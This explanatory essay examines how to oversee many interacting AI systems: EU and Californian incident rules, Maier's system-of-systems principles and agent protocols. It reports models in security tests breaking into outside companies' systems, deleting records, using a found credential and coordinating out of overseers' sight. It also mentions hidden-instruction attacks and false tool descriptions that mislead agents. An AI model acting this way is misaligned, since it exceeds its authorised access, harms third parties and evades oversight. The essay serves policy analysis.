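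The Hugging Face intrusion probably coincided with the others by chance. It took place in OpenAI's own test, and the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas in Irregular's tests the way out was already open. The news reports came close together because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. Treating each announcement as separate evidence that AI models were getting out of control would have meant counting one discovery several times.

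The best-supported explanation is that Irregular's mistake gave all the models the same opportunity, and at least some of them then misread or ignored evidence that should have stopped them. Nobody has yet shown that similar training made different developers' models do so.

### Whether the models affected one another

In each of Anthropic's incidents, a single copy of Claude worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. No developer has reported that its model exchanged anything with a rival's in Irregular's tests. The intrusions were therefore coincident failures, like different models' wrong answers to the same question, and not emergent behaviour, because each model would have done the same thing without the others.

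The British test includes an exception, in which one lab's agent left an access credential where anyone could find it and GPT-5.6 Sol found and used it. The two agents had not agreed to cooperate, but the first changed what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. A test of either model alone would have missed this sequence. The exception is small, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have done the same with a credential left by a careless person.

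Fortune reports that before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models used an internal message board to help one another with tasks, without the company's knowledge. This cooperation may well have produced behaviour that no single copy would have shown. But one company trained and ran all of the models, so they lacked the separate managers that Maier's definition requires.

### What the European and Californian rules require

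The main rules for the most capable models apply to each developer separately. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

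A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to any covered model Meta offers in the EU. A signatory must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. It tests the model for each, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report on the model. The code also mentions collusion with other AI systems as a tendency to look for, but each signatory looks for it only in its own model.

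The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory has two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Later reports must include an analysis of the cause.

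California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and use outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

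SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

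### Whether the intrusions had to be reported

On the published facts, none of the intrusions met California's definition. Nobody has reported an injury, or damage close to $1 billion, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. Anthropic therefore seems to have published more than SB 53 required, while Google could stay silent without breaking that law's incident rule.

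The European position is less clear. Under the code, a cyberattack can count as a serious breach, and the Opus 4.7 incident plausibly qualifies because the model took data from a real company and deleted records. If it did, Anthropic's first report was due by 29 July, five days after it found the incident and a day before it told the public. Gemini's intrusions are less likely to qualify because Google says the model took nothing.

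Both are open to argument. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, but most of these tests took place before release, and one of Anthropic's models was never meant for customers. However, the code expects signatories to manage risk throughout a model's development, which favours reporting. The developers have not named the affected companies, so outsiders can't tell whether any were in the EU.

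In August The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. Reports to the AI Office are normally confidential, so one of them may have filed a report without announcing it. A developer that missed a deadline in late July did so a few days before the Commission gained the power to fine it.

In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for such tests and for requirements to contain the models and disclose incidents. Such rules would have covered the intrusions directly, whether or not anyone was hurt.

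### Who could see the incidents as one pattern

Irregular had the best data because it held the records of several developers' tests, and by late July it knew that models from rival companies had gone through the same gap. But neither set of rules requires a testing contractor to report, and a contractor depends on its customers' goodwill. Irregular says it delayed its account so that the customers could speak first. It took seven weeks for the names of all four developers to become public.

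The AI Office came closest to having the duty. If each developer had filed a report with an analysis of the cause, the Office's staff would have read about Irregular several times in a few days. The Office can also demand information from developers. But what it saw would still have depended on whether each of the four companies considered its own incident serious enough to report. The Office's main powers under these rules also cover model providers, not the firms that test the models.

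California's office would probably have received no reports. From 2027 it must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the critical incidents reported to it, but the summary can't show a pattern among incidents below the reporting threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four developers belong, could have passed on a private warning only if a member had chosen to share one.

Outsiders pieced together part of the pattern from news reports. By 10 August, an entry in OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an automatically written page in an incident database, had grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases under Irregular. Willison, a programmer, had already created a tag on a personal blog to track them. Neither could include Google's case, because Google had not disclosed it.

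METR's investigation has far better access, including to confidential information from Anthropic's employees. But its agreement is with Anthropic and covers Anthropic's incidents, so it can more easily find out why Mythos 5 ignored the evidence than whether Gemini or Meta's Muse Spark did the same.

### The case for holding each developer responsible

Rules for individual developers have a practical advantage in cases like this one, where each model had an owner who could act at once. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it began investigating, faster than any international body could have. It told the organisations it could reach, and later set new conditions for partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than its other models, which an inquiry into Irregular alone would have missed.

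When companies share responsibility for a test, each can blame another. Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A developer that is held responsible for its model wherever it runs has a reason to check a contractor's network before the test starts. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and a regulator could reasonably expect the same from the other developers.

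The warning reached a rival developer without a central authority because the contractor, Irregular, passed it on to OpenAI two days after Anthropic had raised the alarm. But it came late, since Claude had broken into outside systems in one of Irregular's tests in January. If anyone had noticed and told the other customers, Irregular could have closed the connection before Gemini's test in May.

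## What Maier's design rules suggest for overseeing the collection

Nobody is in charge of all the companies that train, test and use AI models. In 1998, Maier gave four rules to engineers in a similar position, who want a whole to work but do not control its parts. The rules, all adapted from a 1991 book by the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin, are to keep intermediate forms stable, choose carefully what to control, work at the interfaces, and make cooperation benefit each participant.

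The evidence for these rules is modest. Maier drew them from systems that had worked, and acknowledged that engineers don't build the same complex system twice to compare methods. The rules also assume a designer who wants the parts to work together, whereas an overseer of AI sometimes wants to prevent that, for example when pricing agents learn not to compete.

### The four rules and the Internet

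A stable intermediate form is an unfinished version of a system that can already support itself. The idea comes from construction, where a building should be able to stand at many stages before it is complete. Maier adds that an unfinished system must also cover its costs and keep enough political support. The Internet, his main example, meets this standard because networks can join or leave at any time. Its data travels in packets that follow the Internet Protocol, and in 1998 engineers were starting to replace version 4 of that protocol with version 6. Each packet carries a version number, so networks could switch at different times, and both versions are still in use.

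Under Maier's principle of stable intermediate forms, a scheme for overseeing AI should be useful before every developer has joined and after one has left. Three developers sharing incident reports can already warn each other about a badly built test, and the EU's code of practice took effect for its signatories even though Meta refused to sign. An agreement to slow training is less stable, because one leading developer outside it could give all the others a reason to leave.

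Maier calls the choice of what to control "policy triage", after the medical practice of treating only patients who would die without help. Designers who try to control too much fail because they lack the authority, and those who control too little end up without a system. Maier's example of a good choice comes from the group behind the MPEG standards for digital video, which specified how a player decodes a video but not how a company compresses one. Any player could therefore show any company's videos, while the companies kept competing on compression.

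For AI, triage means leaving alone the problems that customers notice and developers have a reason to fix. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But when two models give the same wrong answer, a customer who compares them sees agreement and has no reason to complain, and neither developer can discover the overlap by testing its own model. An overseer with a small staff should probably work on these shared errors first.

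Maier writes that "the greatest leverage in system architecting is at the interfaces", and that the greatest dangers are there too. When the parts of a system are independent, its designer can design only the interfaces between them. The Internet's standards bodies concentrate on how networks exchange data and largely ignore the cables below and the applications above, but their choices still limit what others can build. For example, the first Internet phone services could not guarantee good sound because the underlying protocols did not limit delays and errors at the same time.

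The interfaces between AI models include message formats, connections to tools, shared documents and prices. The danger Maier mentions applies to these interfaces too. A standard that helps a buyer's agent reach thousands of sellers can also spread malicious instructions to thousands of new places.

Finally, participants must benefit from cooperating. Joining the Internet requires little more than suitable equipment and following some rules about addresses, and in return a network can reach all the others. Maier admits that the Internet is much worse at keeping out those who deliberately misbehave.

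AI developers have little incentive to report incidents, because reporting brings bad headlines that they might avoid by keeping quiet. American pilots have more reason to report. NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar scheme could let some careless AI developers escape punishment, though the aviation scheme limits this problem by excluding crimes and accidents.

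### Why the Space Station was a warning

Maier also warned engineers against mistaking one kind of system for another. The International Space Station fell between a single system and a system of systems, because its parts came from several countries but could do little alone. The station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component, yet NASA had limited influence over whether Russia would deliver it on time, or at all.

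Maier did not name the component, but the description fits the Zvezda module, which launched in July 2000, about two years late. NASA had paid for a substitute in case Zvezda never arrived.

The station's design was inconsistent because it combined independent managers with very few duplicates. Leaving out duplicates saves money when one manager controls everything. When nobody does, the station should be able to survive the loss of any part, so several parts need their own propulsion and life support. This costs more to build, although Maier thought it might save money overall by making development more robust.

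An AI product can have the same weakness. Suppose a hospital uses one developer's model to read scans and another's to turn the findings into letters for patients. If either developer retires its model, the letters stop, and the hospital can't order the developer to keep it running. So the hospital needs a tested replacement for each model, or a doctor with time to do the work.

### Two mistakes an overseer of AI could make

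An overseer who treats the collection as a directed system will rely on orders that reach only part of it. The NSA could ask three American companies to pause their cryptography research, but it had no such influence over Chinese developers or people running downloaded models. The agency's advice to move government networks to new encryption was more robust, because the new encryption protects a network whoever finds the weakness in the old one.

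Treating a virtual system as a collaborative one is a milder mistake, but it can still lead to surprises. Maier notes that researchers built the Web and the discussion network USENET to exchange scientific information, and that people later used both for many other purposes, some illegal. AI agents are also appearing where nobody planned for them, for example as customers of services designed for people.

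The opposite mistake is to treat one developer's fleet as many independent systems. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of receiving an update that makes it miss a common type of fraud. If 40 banks use 40 unrelated models, about one bank will have this problem every two and a half years. If all 40 use the same model, the average number of affected banks per year is the same, but all 40 are affected at once, about once a century. A supervisor who assesses each bank separately would find the same 1% annual risk in both cases.

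That supervisor would also miss the easy remedy of having the developer correct its hosted model once for all 40 banks, rather than negotiating 40 separate repairs.

### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

The most detailed recent proposal for overseeing systems of this kind is *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute completed for the Australian government in August 2026. It sorts agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The institute did not make the comparison with Maier's types in the last column.

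| Tier | Who can act | Example of a measure | Closest of Maier's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Fixed forms for passing tasks between agents | None, because the agents have no separate managers |
| Federated: several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever sets the rules for the rest | A cooling-off period before a deal is final | Collaborative if the members agree the rules, acknowledged if a marketplace sets them |
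| Open: no common authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups | Treating every unknown agent as untrusted | Virtual, with collaborative groups inside it |

The institute illustrates the first tier with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a blank space for the departure airport would have made the booking agent ask. The company can introduce such a form without anyone else's agreement.

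In the second tier, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through the negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone, because the seller is another organisation. The marketplace could have prevented the problem by making both agents confirm the terms, or by giving their owners time to object.

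In the open tier, an agent might find a price-comparison tool in a public directory and start using it. If the tool secretly favours one shop, there may be nobody with the power to remove it. Agents increasingly write such tools themselves. The institute cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

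The tiers match Maier's types only roughly, because Maier classifies a whole system while the institute classifies each interaction. A shop's agent could deal with the shop's own stock agent in the first tier and with a stranger's shopping agent in the third, within the same minute. Classifying by interaction suits AI models, since the collection seems to contain many small systems of systems rather than one large one.

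The institute also warns of a mistake much like the ones Maier described. A company may place a customer-service agent in the first tier because it expects the agent to deal with people. If a customer sends an agent instead, the company only partly governs the resulting system. An attacker can also move an agent into a lower tier. The security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and receive messages from the attacker's bot through it.

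A bigger gap here is that the model's developer has no clear place in the three tiers. If a shop builds an agent on Claude, the institute counts the shop and Anthropic as jointly deploying one agent. A buyer and a seller in a marketplace therefore count as separate parties even if both use Claude and Anthropic could change both agents with one update.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists shared models as a risk in every tier. In the first tier, an organisation can find out which of its agents share a model and replace some of them. In the second, it can't see which models other members use unless the rules require them to disclose it. In the third, nobody can check which agents share a model. The institute makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say who should require disclosure.

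### What protocols can and can't do

Two communication protocols for agents were in use by late 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A tool's server sends the agent a list, in ordinary language, of what the tool can do. The model chooses an item from the list, the agent's software sends a request in a fixed format, and the server returns the result. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent learn what another can do, give it a task and follow its progress. Both companies later gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

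These protocols are a good example of Maier's triage, since they standardise the messages and leave developers free to compete on the models. No law requires anyone to use them, but developers have an incentive to adopt them because a tool built for MCP can work with many companies' models.

A message in a standard format can still be unsafe or unclear. The Gradient Institute cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which false tool descriptions on live MCP servers were very effective at misleading agents. Two agents can also interpret the same field differently. If a form asks for a "deadline", the seller's agent may enter the day the goods leave the warehouse, while the buyer's agent reads it as the day they arrive.

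### Who an agent acts for

Before accepting an order from an agent, a shop may want to know who is responsible for the agent and how much it can spend. Some payment companies already provide part of this information. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets certain cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks on both sides of the payment can see that an agent made the purchase. Maier's rule about incentives helps explain why such services might spread, since a shop that takes part gets a sale and some assurance that the cardholder approved it.

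Agents in general have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers check on secure websites. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Credentials are also hard to cancel once agents have them, because nobody keeps a list of everyone who might later check them. Making credentials expire quickly reduces this problem but is awkward for agents that run for months.

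The main US effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards agency. In February 2026 it launched a programme for agents, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry-led standards, shared open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It also aims to speed up the adoption of agents. That may conflict with oversight, because agents that connect more easily have more chances to affect one another in ways nobody has tested.

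NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies which standards existed or were emerging and how much support they saw for MCP. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. Those are the agents an online shop most needs to identify. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, responded to a separate NIST request about agent security and described the identity systems that agents rely on as still maturing.

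The government has the same problem with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Private groups are also working on the problem, including GLEIF, which oversees identification codes for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards (McConvey, *Agents are going rogue*, 2026). If each group builds its own system, agents may end up with several incompatible identities.

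### Shared logs and incident reports

A shared log would help investigators reconstruct what happened between two companies' agents. In the version the Gradient Institute describes, each company adds a cryptographic signature to the record of what its own agents did, and others can check that signature. The company can't later alter the record unnoticed, but the signature doesn't prove that the record was true when it was signed. A marketplace can require its members to keep such a log, but nobody can require one on the open Internet.

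In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of "super intelligence", the government's term for advanced AI. It advises developers to keep evidence, tell those affected and notify the government. It defines an incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. The definition doesn't require injury, so it could cover intrusions like those in Irregular's tests, which fell below the threshold in California's SB 53.

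The practices are voluntary, however, so a company in Google's position could still say nothing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Its list of future work includes sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### Errors that pass through no interface

Protocols, identities and logs can't stop two models from independently giving the same wrong answer, because the models exchange no messages. Logs might show that two banks' agents approved the same forged document, but not whether the cause was shared weights, the same training text or a very good forgery.

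An identity system could help if each agent's credentials included its base model and version. Including them would let a bank discover that two of its suppliers use the same version of Qwen. But a supplier might not know its model's origin or might hide it, as happened at first with the Moonshot model inside Cursor's Composer 2. Even correct credentials wouldn't show how often two separately trained models make the same mistake. What an agent's identification should contain is still undecided, and NIST has asked for input on it.

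Maier's rules help less with this collection than with agents that communicate. The rule about stable intermediate forms still requires spares, but a spare is of little use if it has the same fault as the model it replaces. Someone has to compare the models themselves to find out whether they share a fault.

### Requiring different models

A government could require organisations to use models from at least two developers for their most dangerous work. American nuclear safety rules provide a precedent. Since 1984 they have required many reactors to have backup equipment, different from the normal shutdown system, that starts the emergency water supply if that system fails. Regulators can examine both sets of equipment, but it is much harder to determine whether two models learned the same mistake.

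The cost depends heavily on what happens when the models disagree. Suppose an insurer processes a million documents a year at one cent each, or $10,000. A second model at the same price adds another $10,000. If the two disagree on 5% of the documents and each disagreement takes $2 of a person's time to settle, those 50,000 reviews add $100,000. The insurer might find this worthwhile for large claims but not for every dental bill.

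Requiring two developers would also be a crude way to get models that make different errors, since rival developers' models often make the same ones. A vote among several models can also be less accurate than the best of them alone. Each extra supplier is another company that could leak the insurer's data. The rule could also conflict with other policies. The two House committee chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which would leave contractors with fewer developers to choose from.

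A better requirement would limit how often two models fail together and let companies choose the pair. It would be harder to satisfy with the same underlying model under two brand names, but it would require reliable tests of joint failure.

### Testing models together

Overseers need two kinds of joint test. They can look for emergent behaviour only by letting agents interact, but they can look for shared errors by giving two models the same questions separately and counting how often both are wrong.

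The Gradient Institute mostly discusses the first kind. It suggests requiring organisations in a federated system to test their agents together in a shared environment that resembles the real one. If a company doesn't know whose agents its own will encounter, it can test against stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent. Copies are convenient but risky, because an agent may behave quite differently with another developer's model. In Lee's pricing experiment, for example, DeepSeek sellers charged much more alongside Gemini than alongside each other.

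These tests are also expensive. The number of possible situations grows very quickly as agents are added, and testers have to run each one many times because the same starting point can lead to different results. The agents may then change their behavior as they adapt to one another.

Tests for shared errors are simpler, but they need many questions with known answers. If two models never fail together on 3,000 questions, a tester can be 95% confident only that they fail together less than about once in 1,000. To lower that limit to once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 questions without a joint failure. Someone has to establish the right answer to each question and keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

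An update to either model in a pair may also make any result out of date. A practical compromise would be to repeat a small test after every update and the full test less often.

Developers may be reluctant to pay for tests that could show customers how similar their products are. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so rivals can cooperate on testing when they see a benefit. A large customer could give developers a reason to take part by refusing to buy their models for important work until they do. Governments could do the same through their own contracts, without a new law.

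### Financial rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators already oversee suppliers that many banks share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Firms must also consider whether they depend too much on one supplier, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system as a whole. They look at how many important firms depend on a supplier and how hard it would be to replace.

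The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, demand information and recommend changes. They can fine it for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. If it ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. Britain has had separate powers over critical suppliers since January 2025.

The first EU list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare, whose network failed the same day.

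This approach suits shared models better than rules that begin with one developer's incident, because the regulator first asks how many firms depend on the same supplier. A model sold through an API looks like the kind of digital service the Act covers, so the authorities could add a developer to the list if enough banks relied on it. They could then ask the developer to warn banks before an update, or to help test whether its model fails on the same cases as a rival's.

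The rules protect the financial system, so they do little for hospitals or schools. A register of contracts lists companies rather than model weights, so it may not reveal that two suppliers have adapted the same open model. It may also omit a model that a bank downloads and runs on its own computers, since the bank may have no contract with the developer. Regulators could fix part of this by adding each model's name, version and known ancestry to the register.

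Large developers can also afford inspections and paperwork more easily than small ones. Some banks might treat a place on the critical list as a sign of official approval, even though it means only that a failure would be serious. That could send more business to companies that are already too hard to replace.

Plans for switching suppliers can create a new shared weakness. If 40 banks use ChatGPT and all name Claude as the replacement, an outage at OpenAI could send all 40 to Anthropic within minutes, and Anthropic might not have enough computing capacity to serve them. Each bank's plan would look sensible by itself. A regulator with all 40 plans could see the problem in advance and ask some banks to choose a different replacement.
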